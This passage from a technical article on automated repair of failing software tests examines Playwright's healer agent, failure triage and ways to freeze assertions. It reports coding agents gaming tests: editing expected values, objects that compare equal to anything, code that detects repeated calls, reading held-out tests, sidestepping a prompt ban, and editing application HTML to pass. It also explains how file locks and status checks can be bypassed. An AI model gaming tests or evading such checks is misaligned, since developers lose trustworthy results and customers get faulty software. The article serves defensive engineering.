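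Another experiment shows that ReAssert's rewrites filter out few of the failures caused by faulty code. Daniel and colleagues planted small faults in open-source programs to simulate change, and ReAssert had a suitable rewrite for 85% of the resulting failures in human-written tests. They wanted to know how many kinds of failure the tool could handle, and didn't rerun the rewritten tests.

Approval works best when the developer already knows what the program should do. In a user study, 18 people, mostly students, changed a shopping-cart program to meet new requirements and then repaired the tests that failed. Half of them had ReAssert. For the other half, Daniel and colleagues worked out afterwards what the tool would have suggested, and 67 of its 73 suggestions matched the participants' own repairs exactly. Copying the program's new output was usually right because these people had just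 changed the program on purpose, whereas an agent that finds a failing test overnight doesn't already know what the program should do.

Most participants who used ReAssert worried that it could make developers careless. The group with the tool introduced 12 bugs and the group without it introduced 8, and Daniel and colleagues suggest that the users may have relied on the tool too much. The evidence for this is weak, because a difference of four could easily be chance and the participants introduced the bugs while changing the program, before the repair step. The study doesn't report how many failing tests had caught one of these bugs or how often each group edited the test instead of fixing the bug, which would be more useful to know.

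Approval also gets harder as the number of repairs grows. A test generator wrote 1,598 tests for the same shopping cart, and 834 failed after a change to the program. ReAssert made all 834 pass. Its "Confirm" button applies the listed repairs with one click, but checking each suggestion for half a minute would take a developer about seven hours.

ReAssert left many other tests unrepaired. When Daniel and colleagues ran old human-written tests from six open-source projects on newer versions of the programs, it repaired 45% of the failures. They report 97% for generated tests, but this includes 203 repairs that couldn't be written in the tests' version of JUnit, the Java testing tool. Without those, the figure is 34%. ReAssert could apply only a fixed list of rewrites. A language model can attempt every failure, so its makers have to write instructions that set the limits ReAssert had in its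 code.

### Playwright's healer

In October 2025, version 1.56 of Playwright introduced three agents. A planner explores an application and writes a test plan, a generator turns the plan into tests, and a healer repairs tests that fail. Each agent is a set of instructions and tools that a team adds to its project and runs through a coding agent such as Claude Code. Playwright documents the healer's work as a loop:

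1. Replay the failing steps.
2. Inspect the current page for an equivalent element or route.
3. Suggest a patch, such as a new locator, a different wait or corrected data.
4. Rerun the test until it passes or until unspecified "guardrails" stop the loop.

The healer outputs a passing test, or a skipped one if it classifies the application as broken. This works well for the renamed checkout button. The healer finds "Confirm order" on the page, updates the locator and reruns the test, which still expects 90.

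A broken coupon is harder. The documentation's examples of patches don't include assertions, but the instructions that come with the Playwright package do. In a copy from August 2026, *playwright-test-healer* lists "Fixing assertions and expected values" among the edits the agent should focus on. Three other instructions determine what happens when the page shows 100:

- The agent should keep editing and rerunning until the test passes without errors.
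- If the error persists and the agent is highly confident that the test is correct, it should mark the test with `test.fixme()`, which skips it, and add a comment about what happens instead of the expected behaviour.
- The agent should not ask the user questions, and should "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test".

The `fixme` instruction is a safeguard because it gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without a passing test. But it applies only if the error persists, and an agent that may edit expected values can nearly always make an assertion error go away. If the agent first tries 100 as the expected value, the test passes and the loop ends without any check on whether 90 was correct.

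The outcome therefore depends on what the agent believes about the 90 before it starts editing:

| The agent's belief | What the instructions lead to | Result if the discount is still on offer |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 is right | Look for other causes, then skip the test | The check is off, and a comment describes the fault |
| The 90 is out of date | Change it to 100 | The test passes and hides the fault |
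| It could be either | Do the most reasonable thing to pass the test, without asking | Probably the same as the row above |

The last row is the weakest point because an agent that can't tell whether the shop has ended the discount needs to ask a person, and its instructions forbid that. ReAssert's design required a developer to approve a repair before it took effect. With the healer, a person can review the edited code only after the test has passed.

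The instructions neither forbid changing an assertion nor require evidence that the intended behaviour has changed. They tell the agent to check for changed locators, timing, data or environment problems, and application changes that "broke test assumptions". They don't list a fault in the application as a possible cause, although the instruction about `fixme` implies one. The agent must explain each fix and prefer maintainable solutions to "quick hacks". These requirements help a reviewer, but replacing one expected price with another doesn't look like a hack, and the agent can explain it by saying that the price has changed.

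The agent could often find better evidence of the expected result in nearby files. Playwright's planner writes expected results in plain language and stores them in a `specs` folder, and the tests in Playwright's example begin with a comment naming the matching plan. If the plan specifies that a coupon takes 10% off, the healer has a reason to keep the 90. However, the healer's instructions don't mention the plans, and its documented input is only the name of the failing test. The plan also isn't always reliable, because a requirements document is optional, and without one the planner may simply record what the application did when the planner explored the page.

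None of this shows that the healer usually changes correct assertions. The checkout test is titled "10% discount at checkout", so a capable model may well conclude that a total of 100 is wrong. Playwright's documentation gives no figures on how often the healer chooses correctly, so the evidence comes from individual demonstrations.

One of these is debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent*. The healer found nine failing tests, updated locators and assertions, and finished with 104 tests passing and three skipped. One test expected a single match, but the healer found two headings and made the text pattern more flexible until the test passed. This is a weakening by the earlier definition. It may have been justified, but the demonstration doesn't show the old and new patterns or whether the second heading was intentional.

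An instructor at Test Automation University saw the healer change the application's own HTML, instead of the test code, so that the test would pass. At the checkout, this would be like changing "Confirm order" back to "Place order" and undoing the designer's work. The healer's instructions give it a general editing tool but don't include a rule like ReAssert's first one, which was to leave the application alone.

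### Rules that users add

The instructor then wrote stricter rules. The healer could not change any locator or any of the application's HTML, and had to leave a recommendation in a comment above the faulty locator. In a test with a deliberately misspelled locator, it followed these rules and left the correction to a person. This is a single, easy case, and although the rules make the agent safer, it no longer repairs anything.

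Other users have aimed for something in between. The developer guide *Playwright Test Agents* advises letting the healer change locators but never assertions. Another guide, *Playwright RCA & Auto-Fix*, allows changes to locators, waits and test data, and suggests the rule "Never change an assertion to match a broken application behaviour." To follow that rule, the agent has to recognise that the behaviour is broken. An agent that wrongly believes the discount has ended would change the 90 without thinking it had broken the rule. A plain ban on changing assertions doesn't depend on this judgement, but it also blocks the edit when the discount really has ended. *Playwright RCA & Auto-Fix* backs up its rule with a separate program that flags every assertion change for a person to review.

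A team that adds such a rule to the healer's file may have to restore it after updates. Playwright recommends regenerating the agent files with every update to pick up new tools and instructions, which could overwrite the rule.

Playwright's own rules seem to have changed little. The December 2025 and August 2026 copies of *playwright-test-healer* have the same principles and slightly different lists of tools. Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the official notes, lists no change to the rules up to version 1.64.1 in October, but a change in wording might not appear in release notes.

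The bigger change in 2026 is that coding agents need the healer less. Version 1.58, from January, added a command-line tool that lets agents control a browser, and version 1.59 added a debugging mode that Playwright promotes for fixing tests automatically. Playwright's *Coding agents* now recommends the command-line tool for general agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Playwright's *Skills* describes installable guides, including one on running and debugging tests. An agent that works this way doesn't have to load the healer's instructions, so it may have no rule about `fixme`. The only limits on it are those that the team, the user and the agent's maker have written.

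One small change in Playwright 1.64 also makes a false pass easier. The optional setting `--update-snapshots=missing` creates any missing snapshots, and a test now passes under this setting if missing snapshots are its only problem. If an agent deleted the stored picture of the checkout page, the next run would take a new picture of the faulty page and report a pass. With the default setting, that run would still fail.

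### The cost of a skipped test

If the healer decides that the coupon is broken, marking the checkout test with `fixme` is much better than changing the expected value of 90, because the correct expectation stays in the file with a comment that describes the fault. Once somebody fixes the coupon, removing the marker restores the check.

Until then, the suite passes without checking the total, and unless the team has set up an alert for skipped tests, nothing stops the shop from releasing the version that overcharges its customers. The marker also switches off the whole test, not just the assertion about the total, so the test would no longer catch it if the "Place order" button disappeared the following week. With pytest's xfail marker, described earlier, the test can keep running.

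Skipping a test is particularly unsuitable when the problem is temporary. In the debbie.codes demonstration, the healer skipped a test because saving failed with a "Failed to fetch" error, and it noted that the backend server was probably at fault. The diagnosis was sensible, and debbie.codes praises the agent for documenting the problem instead of hiding it. But the `fixme` marker that skips the test stays until somebody removes it, even if the server is down for only ten minutes. Leaving the test to fail would have been better, because it would have passed again as soon as the server recovered.

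### Sorting failures before repairing them

Some newer systems decide what kind of failure they have before they edit anything. Sokolinska (2026), the chief operating officer of the testing company DeviQA, describes a system of Claude agents that puts every failure into one of three groups:

- *Healed*: the page has changed harmlessly, for example through a moved or renamed button. The agents repair the test and record the edit.
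- *Bug*: the application is at fault. The agents open a report in Jira, a program for tracking work, and link it to the failing test.
- *Recheck*: the agents can't tell. They leave the decision to a person and supply what they have found so far.

If a coupon is broken, this system should file a bug or ask somebody about the price. Both are better than a skip that nobody notices. "Recheck" gives the agent an alternative to guessing, which Playwright's healer doesn't have. TestGrid describes a similar option for its agent, which repairs much less.

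The design only works if the agents flag uncertain cases. Mistakes they don't flag go to "Healed", which nobody has to review. Having a second model classify each failure separately and sending disagreements to a person would catch some of these mistakes, but not those that both models make.

Sokolinska says that each repair is checked for correctness, but doesn't explain how. The main figure is that the system repaired 90 tests in five minutes in its best run. This measures speed, but not how many of the 90 repairs were right or how many bugs the system has wrongly labelled as harmless changes.

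There are many chances to make such mistakes, because the test is often not at fault. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) collects earlier counts for tests that run a whole system. Errors in the tests or their specifications caused between 27% and 53% of failures for five electronic control units in cars, and faulty or obsolete tests caused between 27% and 46% in two datasets from Huawei. At least 47% of the failures in each dataset therefore had some other cause.

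A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a system that sorts test failures. *Playwright RCA & Auto-Fix* sets a target of classifying more than 90% of failures correctly. Suppose 100 tests fail, 60 because of faults in the program and 40 because the tests are out of date, and two systems each classify 90 of them correctly. One system's ten mistakes are all outdated tests that it reports as bugs, which wastes some of the developers' time. The other system's ten mistakes are all real faults that it marks as "Healed", which hides them from the developers. To compare the systems, a buyer would need to know what share of real faults each one marks as "Healed". The buyer would also need to know what share of failures each one sends to a person, since a system could avoid every mistake by sending them all.

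Sorting also requires information that the failing test may not contain. *Finding the Pivots* gives an example from Apache Druid, an open-source database, where developers had changed 18 methods. The failing test called two of them directly, but neither caused the failure. The test failed because a class it reached only indirectly had begun to store an original record instead of a copy. When the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent the kinds of context that had helped in their other experiments, such as the relevant program changes, its success rate on hard cases rose by two thirds. However, all the tests in the study needed an update, so it measured the agent's ability to repair tests, not its ability to recognise a fault.

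Independent studies of how well agents diagnose test failures are still small. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents on nightly test failures at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Both setups could read the test logs. Six practitioners judged the agents' reports on two real failures, and the researchers repeated the analysis 120 times to measure cost, duration and consistency. However many times the analysis is repeated, two failures are too few to show how often an agent would mistake a new fault for a harmless change.

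## How can the original assertions be frozen?

Even when failures are sorted first, the agent may sort one wrongly and edit the assertion. Freezing the assertion prevents this, either by blocking the agent's edits or by requiring somebody else to approve them before they take effect. An agent that wrongly believes the shop has ended its discount can report this, but the expected value in the test stays 90.

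There are five main ways to freeze a test, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Only the model's compliance | Almost nothing |
| Denied write access | The agent's program or the operating system | Blocks good edits to the same file |
| Restoring the original tests before the final run | The system that does the final run | Throws away good edits too |
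| Hidden tests | The files aren't on the agent's machine | The agent solves fewer tasks |
| Required human approval | The service that hosts the code | Reviewers' time |

The methods are ordered by how easily an agent could get a weakened test accepted without help. This order is only a rough guide, since a reviewer who approves everything protects the assertions less than a locked file does.

### Written instructions

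Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the contest problems with contradictory checks. All four banned changes to the tests. The loosest also included a request to pass all of them. The strictest was the stop-and-explain prompt from the main experiments, which also banned fitting the code to the tests. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with either of the two loosest prompts and on 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly between prompts.

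This is weak evidence about edited assertions, though, because the models in that trial could not edit the test files. On SWE-bench, where they could, the wording mattered much less. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate rose from 50% to 55%.

Some newer models follow such instructions better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives agents command-line tasks and leaves the grading tests and a solution in a folder they can open. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 15.9% of runs with the loosest of four prompts and in none with the two strictest. GLM-5.2's rate fell from 25% with the loosest prompt to 3.4% with the second strictest. The agents cheated by reading files, not editing them, so these rates don't apply to editing assertions.

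One GLM-5.2 run also shows how an agent can get around an instruction while obeying its wording. The prompt prohibited reading the folder's contents, but the agent reasoned that it could still run the scripts inside. Similarly, a ban on "modifying the tests" would still allow an agent to, for example, change a settings file so that the checkout test no longer runs.

### Locked test files

The program that carries out an agent's edits can refuse some of them. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions influence what the model tries to do, while permission rules determine what the program allows. If a team adds `Edit(tests/**)` to the list of denied actions, Claude Code blocks edits inside any folder named `tests` in the project. Denying `Write(tests/**)` does nothing, because Claude Code checks file changes only against `Edit` rules.

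The block covers Claude Code's own editing tools and the common file commands it recognises. It doesn't cover a script that opens the file itself, so an agent that can run Python could still write one to change the 90. To prevent this, a team has to switch on the sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can access. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code applies the permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on every command and any program it starts. The guide adds that users can't override a denial set by their organisation's administrators.

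OpenAI's Codex uses an operating-system sandbox from the start, but its default settings leave the tests open. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally write anywhere in the project except in three folders, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer feature, still in beta in May 2026, that can make one folder read-only inside a project the agent can otherwise edit:

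```toml
default_permissions = "fix-program"

[permissions.fix-program.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.fix-program.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
"tests" = "read"
```

If the operating system can't enforce such a profile, Codex doesn't run the command. But if any active configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the profile. A team should therefore confirm that the lock works by asking the agent to edit a test.

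Locking the test folder works when the agent's job is to fix the program, but it prevents an agent repairing the test from making any edits, even changing "Place order" to "Confirm order".

### Restored test files

A team can also let the agent edit the tests, then discard those edits before the final run. Once the agent has finished, a separate system takes its program code, copies in the last approved versions of the tests and runs them. The agent can safely add a line to a test to print a value while it looks for a fault, because the line won't be there in the final run.

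On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only for the agent and reverted any modified tests during scoring. This stopped test edits from counting, which helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat through the program code.

The system also has to restore every file that can affect the result. Kim and colleagues, whose grading system overwrites tests, note that an edit to a test file outside the overwritten set can still change the score, and they regard such edits as far more serious than edits that will be overwritten. An agent could also add a new `conftest.py` file, which pytest loads automatically from the test folders and which can change how tests run. Replacing the whole test folder is safer than copying the known files over it, because copying leaves any added files in place.

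Restoring has the same drawback as locking when the test itself needs repair. The system would put back "Place order", and the test would time out again.

### Hidden tests

An agent without access to the tests can't edit them or fit its code to them. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to handle unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, probably because the tests contained details missing from the task descriptions. Making the tests read-only restored legitimate performance on those tasks, so Zhong and colleagues recommend either method.

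The test files have to be absent from the machine while the agent works, not just off limits. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents read the supposedly held-out tests more often than the hidden solution. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for task designers, describes the usual remedy of copying the tests onto the machine just before they run. Anything placed there earlier, during environment setup, is generally within the agent's reach.

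Gabor and colleagues held back extra test cases and left the rest visible, which suggests a compromise for test repair. A company can't hide the failing checkout test from the agent that has to repair it, but it can hide a second test that orders a different cart and checks the total. If the repaired test passes and the second test fails, someone should review the repair.

### Required approval

A code host such as GitHub can block a change to a test until a person approves it. Developers on GitHub propose changes in a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The control applies at the merge, so the agent can still edit anything in its own copy.

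GitHub's *About code owners* describes the older way to set this up. A file called CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to parts of the project, as in `/tests/ @shop/pricing`, and GitHub automatically asks them to review changes there. Their approval is compulsory only if an administrator has switched that on. Some details can defeat the protection:

- The last matching line wins, so a later line that gives all `.ts` files to the web team would take the checkout test away from the pricing team.
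- If a file has several owners, one approval is enough.
- The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too. GitHub reads it from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't remove the pricing team in the same pull request that edits the test, but it could do so in an earlier one.

Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from particular teams for particular files (GitHub, *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025). If the number is zero, the team only gets a notification. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two further settings. One cancels an approval if the pull request changes afterwards, so that an agent can't add a weaker assertion to a repair that a person has already approved. The other, available for private projects on paid plans, blocks changes to chosen files by anyone without permission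 to bypass the rule.

GitHub applies a general form of this control to its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, so a person has to do both. If the project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. These restrictions don't treat test files differently from other files, so without further rules, the changed 90 appears in the pull request like any other changed line.

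### What is on by default

The documentation for these products, from between May and November 2026, shows that none of them gives test files special protection unless a team asks for it:

| Product | Normal behaviour | What a team has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | In Manual mode, asks before it edits any file | A rule that denies edits to tests, and the sandbox |
| Codex | In a trusted project under version control, edits tests without asking | A profile with a read-only test folder |
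| Copilot cloud agent | Proposes changes that a person must review and merge | Rules for test files in the project's GitHub settings |
| GitHub | Asks code owners for a review, if the project has named any | Compulsory approval by owners or teams |

Claude Code's permission prompt before each edit doesn't reliably protect assertions, because the user can choose not to be asked again. Anthropic notes that this choice lasts until the session ends. A developer who makes it while the agent is correcting a locator therefore also allows later edits to assertions.

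### Comparing assertions instead of files

All of the controls that work on files treat a corrected locator and a loosened total alike. A team that wants automatic locator repairs needs a way to freeze the assertions and leave the rest of the test open. A small program can do this by comparing the test before and after the agent's edit:

1. Fetch the original test from the last approved version, not from the agent's working copy.
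2. Parse both versions, which means converting the text into a tree that represents the structure of the code.
3. List every assertion in each version, with the name of its test, its target (the value it checks), the type of comparison and the expected value. Record whether it can still run, or whether it now sits in a skipped test or inside a `try` that swallows its failure.
4. Trace each target back to its source. In the checkout test, `total` comes from `getByTestId('total')`, so that locator belongs in the record.
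5. Pair the assertions from the two lists, and mark any without a partner as missing or new.
6. Accept the edit if every original assertion has an identical partner that still runs. Otherwise, reject the edit or send it to a person.

Parsing the test file is more reliable than searching its text. If an agent turned the old assertion into a comment, a search for `toBe(90)` would still find it, but a parser ignores comments. A parser also ignores spacing and line breaks, so reformatting the file wouldn't cause false alarms.

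Here is an edit that fixes the button's locator and also loosens the check on the total:

```diff
-  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Place order' }).click();
+  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Confirm order' }).click();
   const total = await page.getByTestId('total').innerText();
-  expect(Number(total)).toBe(90);
+  expect(Number(total)).toBeGreaterThan(0);
```

The comparison produces one pair of records:

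| Part of the record | Original | Edited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% discount at checkout | 10% discount at checkout | Same |
| Target | Number in `getByTestId('total')` | Number in `getByTestId('total')` | Same |
| Comparison | `toBe` | `toBeGreaterThan` | **Changed** |
| Expected value | 90 | 0 | **Changed** |
| Still runs? | Yes | Yes | Same |

No assertion depends on the button's locator, so it doesn't appear, and the agent was free to change it. The edit is blocked because it also loosened the check on the total.

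The program can restore the original assertion, keep "Confirm order" and rerun the test, which avoids rejecting a good locator repair along with the rest of the edit. If the test passes, the agent didn't need to loosen the assertion, and the program can accept the locator repair without human review. If the page shows 100, the test fails as it should, and someone has to find out whether the shop has ended the discount.

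Step 4 catches the misdirected locator described earlier, which reads the estimated price while the `expect` line stays the same. However, a person must also approve a correct repair to the total's locator. Harmless rewrites, including the useful change from `toBe(90)` to `toHaveText('90')`, cause some extra work too.

### Existing parts of the method

Several researchers have built parts of this comparison for other purposes. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a study of whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, includes instructions for a judge that decides whether a code change contradicts an existing test. The judge takes each removed assertion, finds the one that replaces it, checks that both cover the same case, and only then compares the expected values.

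The pairing is useful, but the rest of the instructions would be a poor way to freeze assertions. They allow deleted tests and new skip markers, because neither replaces one expected value with another. They also tell the judge to accept an edit unless it finds a clear contradiction. In one example, an assertion that `clip(5, 0, 3)` equals 3 becomes one that `clip(5, 0, 4)` equals 4. *SWE-sweep* correctly treats this as a different case, not a contradiction, but a freeze should flag it because the original case is gone.

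Biyani and Dvijotham handle missing assertions more strictly. In one of their experiments, a language model receives two versions of a test without being told where either came from, and translates the assertions that differ into a formal language. It must quote each one exactly, and if an assertion exists in only one version, it must mark it as absent from the other instead of pairing it with something else. Exact quotes are a good safeguard when a model matches assertions, because an ordinary program can check that each quoted line is in the file.

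Simple counts are easier to produce but miss too much. *Testing with Coding Agents*, the comparison of Java projects described earlier, counts a rewritten assertion as one removed and one added, so its figures can't distinguish a rewrite from a new check. It also counts only assertions written directly in a test, not those in helper functions that the test calls. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) searched 103,976 changes to test files for common assertion patterns and sorted the matches into five weak and three strong kinds. Such a scan works across many programming languages, but this one searched only added lines, so it couldn't detect deleted assertions.

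QualityMax's *9lives*, an open-source repair tool for browser tests, freezes assertions by a simpler rule based on why the test failed. If a locator has stopped matching, the tool repairs it. If an assertion has failed, the tool refuses to rewrite it, unless the team has switched this default off. It reports a possible bug instead, or returns "needs-human" if a coding agent made the request. The rule works well when the test reaches the assertion and the total is wrong. The edit above is a harder case, because the test failed at the button, before it reached the assertion. For larger page changes, 9lives passes the test to a coding agent for rewriting, and its documentation doesn't mention comparing the assertions afterwards. The tool does show the edit for approval, unless the team has told it to apply edits automatically.

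### Lee's two alarm signals

Lee proposes a rule that is easier to implement. If an assertion's meaning changes, or the number of tests falls from one repair to the next, the repair system should send the edit to a person and must not save it automatically. Lee regards this as a fundamental limit of automatic test repair that better prompts and more capable models won't remove.

Lee wrote the rule after seeing the failures and didn't test it. In the case study, it would have caught both harmful edits and should also have flagged the unexplained "assertion fix". People would then have had to review three of the six test families that the agent repaired, which is a lot for a system meant to run without them.

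A drop in the number of tests is a crude sign of tampering, because an agent could delete a checkout test and add a trivial one without changing the total, and a skipped test might still be counted. Comparing the names of the tests that ran before and after the repair would catch both.

Whichever comparison a team uses, the agent must not be able to change it or fake its result. GitHub can block a merge until a named check passes, but by default it accepts the result from any person or program with write access to the project. An agent using a developer's password or access key could therefore report a pass itself. An administrator can prevent this by setting GitHub to accept the result only from one specified app.

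### Assertions written before the code

Freezing an assertion is useful only if the assertion is already good. When an agent writes the program and its tests together, both can contain the same mistake, and freezing the tests would preserve it.

In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a plan, a program and tests for each of 30 data-processing tasks. The programs passed their own tests in 22 tasks at first, in 29 after the model revised its work using the failed tests, and in 30 with a separate audit of the requirements. None of the programs produced the stored correct output at any stage.

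That zero makes the programs look worse than they were. In 18 of the 30 audited tasks, the main mismatch was a column name or numerical precision that the model's instructions didn't specify or imply. But in 11 others, the program broke requirements that were stated or implied in the instructions. In a repeat run on ten of the tasks, one program used the wrong price column and inflated monthly sales about fiftyfold, but still passed all 16 of its tests.

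Liu and colleagues propose writing the acceptance assertions from the requirements before anyone looks at the program, linking each assertion to a requirement, and keeping the assertions fixed while the agent revises its code. They haven't tested this. At the shop, someone would read the rule that a coupon takes 10% off and write an assertion that a cart worth 100 comes to 90 with the coupon, whatever the checkout page currently shows.

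The test data must also produce different results for correct and incorrect code. In another of the tasks, the program used the wrong price formula, but the numbers in the test data were so small that both formulas gave the same ratio. The checkout test has the same weakness. With a cart worth 100, a 10% discount and a fixed discount of 10 both give a total of 90. With a cart worth 200, the totals would be 180 and 190, so the test could detect the wrong discount.

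Writing the assertions first doesn't help if the requirement is unclear. If the pricing rule doesn't mention delivery charges, the person who writes the assertion and the agent that writes the program may make the same wrong guess.

There is some evidence that an agent can still make repairs when the checks are fixed in advance. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 3,109 programming problems into formal specifications, precise descriptions of what a correct program must do. They froze the test cases before the models started and locked each part of a specification once it passed its checks, so a later repair could change only the faulty block. They did this to stop the models from weakening a specification to make it pass. About 35% of the problems passed every stage at the first attempt, and repairs raised the total to 97.7%. These were short, self-contained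 problems with known solutions, so the success rate for browser tests could be much lower.

### What a frozen text misses

An assertion can keep every character and stop catching the fault, because its result also depends on code and data elsewhere. In each of these cases the coupon is broken, the test file is unchanged and the checkout test still doesn't fail:

| What the agent changes | Example | Extra protection |
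|---|---|---|
| Fixture | The `cart` fixture now holds goods worth 90 | Freeze the test's inputs as well |
| Helper function | A shared function that reads prices from the page subtracts 10 | Include helpers in the comparison |
| Configuration | The settings exclude the checkout test | Compare the names of the tests that ran |
| Snapshot | A new picture of the page, with the wrong total, replaces the old one | Treat stored outputs as expected values |
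| Program code | The shop charges 90 whenever it detects a test | Run a hidden test with a different cart |

The helper and snapshot rows apply only to tests that use helpers or snapshots. The short version of the checkout test uses neither, but most tests in a larger project use at least one, and a single edit to a shared helper can affect hundreds of tests.

Fixtures are the hardest of these to freeze because they often need legitimate repairs. If the shop stops selling a product in the cart, for example, that product has to be replaced. A useful rule lets the agent change the product but not the cart's value, which requires recording that value, 100, alongside the asserted 90.

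Zhong and colleagues collected elaborate examples of models fitting program code to the test without changing the assertions. One altered test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that compared as equal to any text, so both assertions passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database function so that it returned a different answer on the second call.

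An agent with enough access can also tamper with the software that the tests rely on. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* cites an audit of five public collections of command-line tasks, in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to cheating. The methods ranged from printing fake output to altering the programming language's standard library. Running the final tests on a fresh machine, with only the agent's program code copied over, removes changes to installed software. It doesn't remove the counter in the database function, which is part of the copied code, so catching that takes a test the agent hasn't seen or a person who reads the program.

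## How can a reviewer tell whether an edited test still checks the same thing?

Some repairs have to change an assertion, a fixture or a shared helper, and a reviewer then has to judge whether the test still checks the same thing. Reading the edit is enough to catch a change from `toBe(90)` to `toBeTruthy()`. It is less reliable when the agent has rewritten a helper function that dozens of tests call. In that case, the reviewer can break the program on purpose and see whether the edited test fails.

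### Planting faults

Mutation testing does this with many small faults. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, prefers the name "falsification test", because the changes are deliberate and "mutation" suggests something unpredictable. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the test on the unmodified program. It has to pass, because a test that always fails would appear to catch everything.
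2. Make one small change to a copy of the program, such as turning `>` into `<`. Testers call the changed copy a mutant.
3. Run the test on the mutant. If the test fails, it has caught the fault.
4. Go back to the unmodified program and repeat with the next change.
5. Leave out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, and calculate the score.

*mutation score* = faults caught / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

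Suppose the shop calculates its totals like this:

```ts
function orderTotal(value, hasCoupon) {
  if (hasCoupon && value > 0) {
    return value * 0.9;
  }
  return value;
}
```

The checkout test uses a cart worth 100 and a coupon. Seven small changes to the function give these results:

| Change to the program | Total in the test | `toBe(90)` | `toBeTruthy()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value > 0` becomes `value < 0` | 100 | Caught | Missed |
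| `* 0.9` becomes `/ 0.9` | 111.11 | Caught | Missed |
| `0.9` becomes `1.9` | 190 | Caught | Missed |
| `return value * 0.9` becomes `return 0` | 0 | Caught | Caught |
| "and" (`&&`) becomes "or" | 90 | Missed | Missed |
| The last `return value` becomes `return 0` | 90 | Missed | Missed |
| `value > 0` becomes `value >= 0` | 90 | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The change in the last row affects only an empty cart, which costs 0 with or without a discount, so six real faults remain. `toBe(90)` catches four of them, a score of 67%, and `toBeTruthy()` catches one, a score of 17%. Both miss the two faults that affect only customers without a coupon, because the test always applies a coupon.

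### Before and after a repair

A reviewer can judge a repair by listing the faults that the original test caught and the edited test misses. Here they are the three wrong totals of 100, 111.11 and 190. This list is more useful than the two scores, because a score of 67% isn't good or bad in itself, and an edited test can stop catching one fault, start catching another and still have the same score.

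The reviewer has to run both tests on the same program, preferably the last version on which the original test passed, because the current version may contain the bug. If a shop's current code ignores the coupon, an edited assertion of `toBe(100)` passes on that code and can then catch many of the planted faults. On the last good version, the same assertion fails before the reviewer plants any faults.

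The edited test may not run on that version, since the old page has no "Confirm order" button. The reviewer can instead run the original test with all of the agent's edits except the new locator.

Comparing lists also avoids most of the trouble with equivalent mutants. Neither the original nor the edited test can catch an equivalent mutant, so it can't appear in the list of lost faults. Equivalent mutants do make a test suite's score uncertain, because no procedure can recognise all of them. Charoosaei and colleagues used a language model to approximate this in their study of generated tests. For each planted fault that a project's own tests missed, the model had up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the original program and failed on the mutant. It succeeded with 3,483 of the 8,512 faults missed by SciPy's tests. The others may be equivalent or just hard to catch, so SciPy's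 tests score 59% if none of them are equivalent and 78% if all of them are.

### The cost of planting faults and what it misses

Every planted fault needs its own test run. Charoosaei and colleagues planted 60,780 faults for 145 code changes, or about 420 per change, even though they used only the changed functions and other methods in the same classes. If the checkout test takes ten seconds, running both the original and the edited version against 420 faults takes 2 hours and 20 minutes. For a unit test that takes ten milliseconds, the same runs would take about eight seconds.

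Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray plant faults in Python programs automatically. Barnes still expects this step to be the bottleneck in a thorough set of tests. Testing several faults at once saves time, but each fault needs its own copy of the code so that the changes don't interfere. For a single edited assertion, a reviewer probably needs only a few faults in the code that calculates the checked value.

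Mutation testing covers only the faults that somebody plants. Swapping operators in `orderTotal` won't reveal what happens when a customer enters two coupons. Barnes cites an analysis in which language models produced mutants that resembled real bugs more closely than conventional tools' mutants did. An agent could therefore help create the mutants, preferably not the one that repaired the test.

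Unreliable tests also distort the result. If the discount service is slow during one of the runs, the test fails and appears to have caught the planted fault. Repeating the runs helps but takes more time.

### Valid tests can still be weak

A test that passes on a correct program may still catch few bugs. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured this for tests that agents wrote from scratch. The benchmark contains 165 command-line applications. Each has a detailed specification, a correct program and, on average, 74 mutants, which are versions of the program that each break one written requirement. The agents had to write a complete set of tests from the specification alone.

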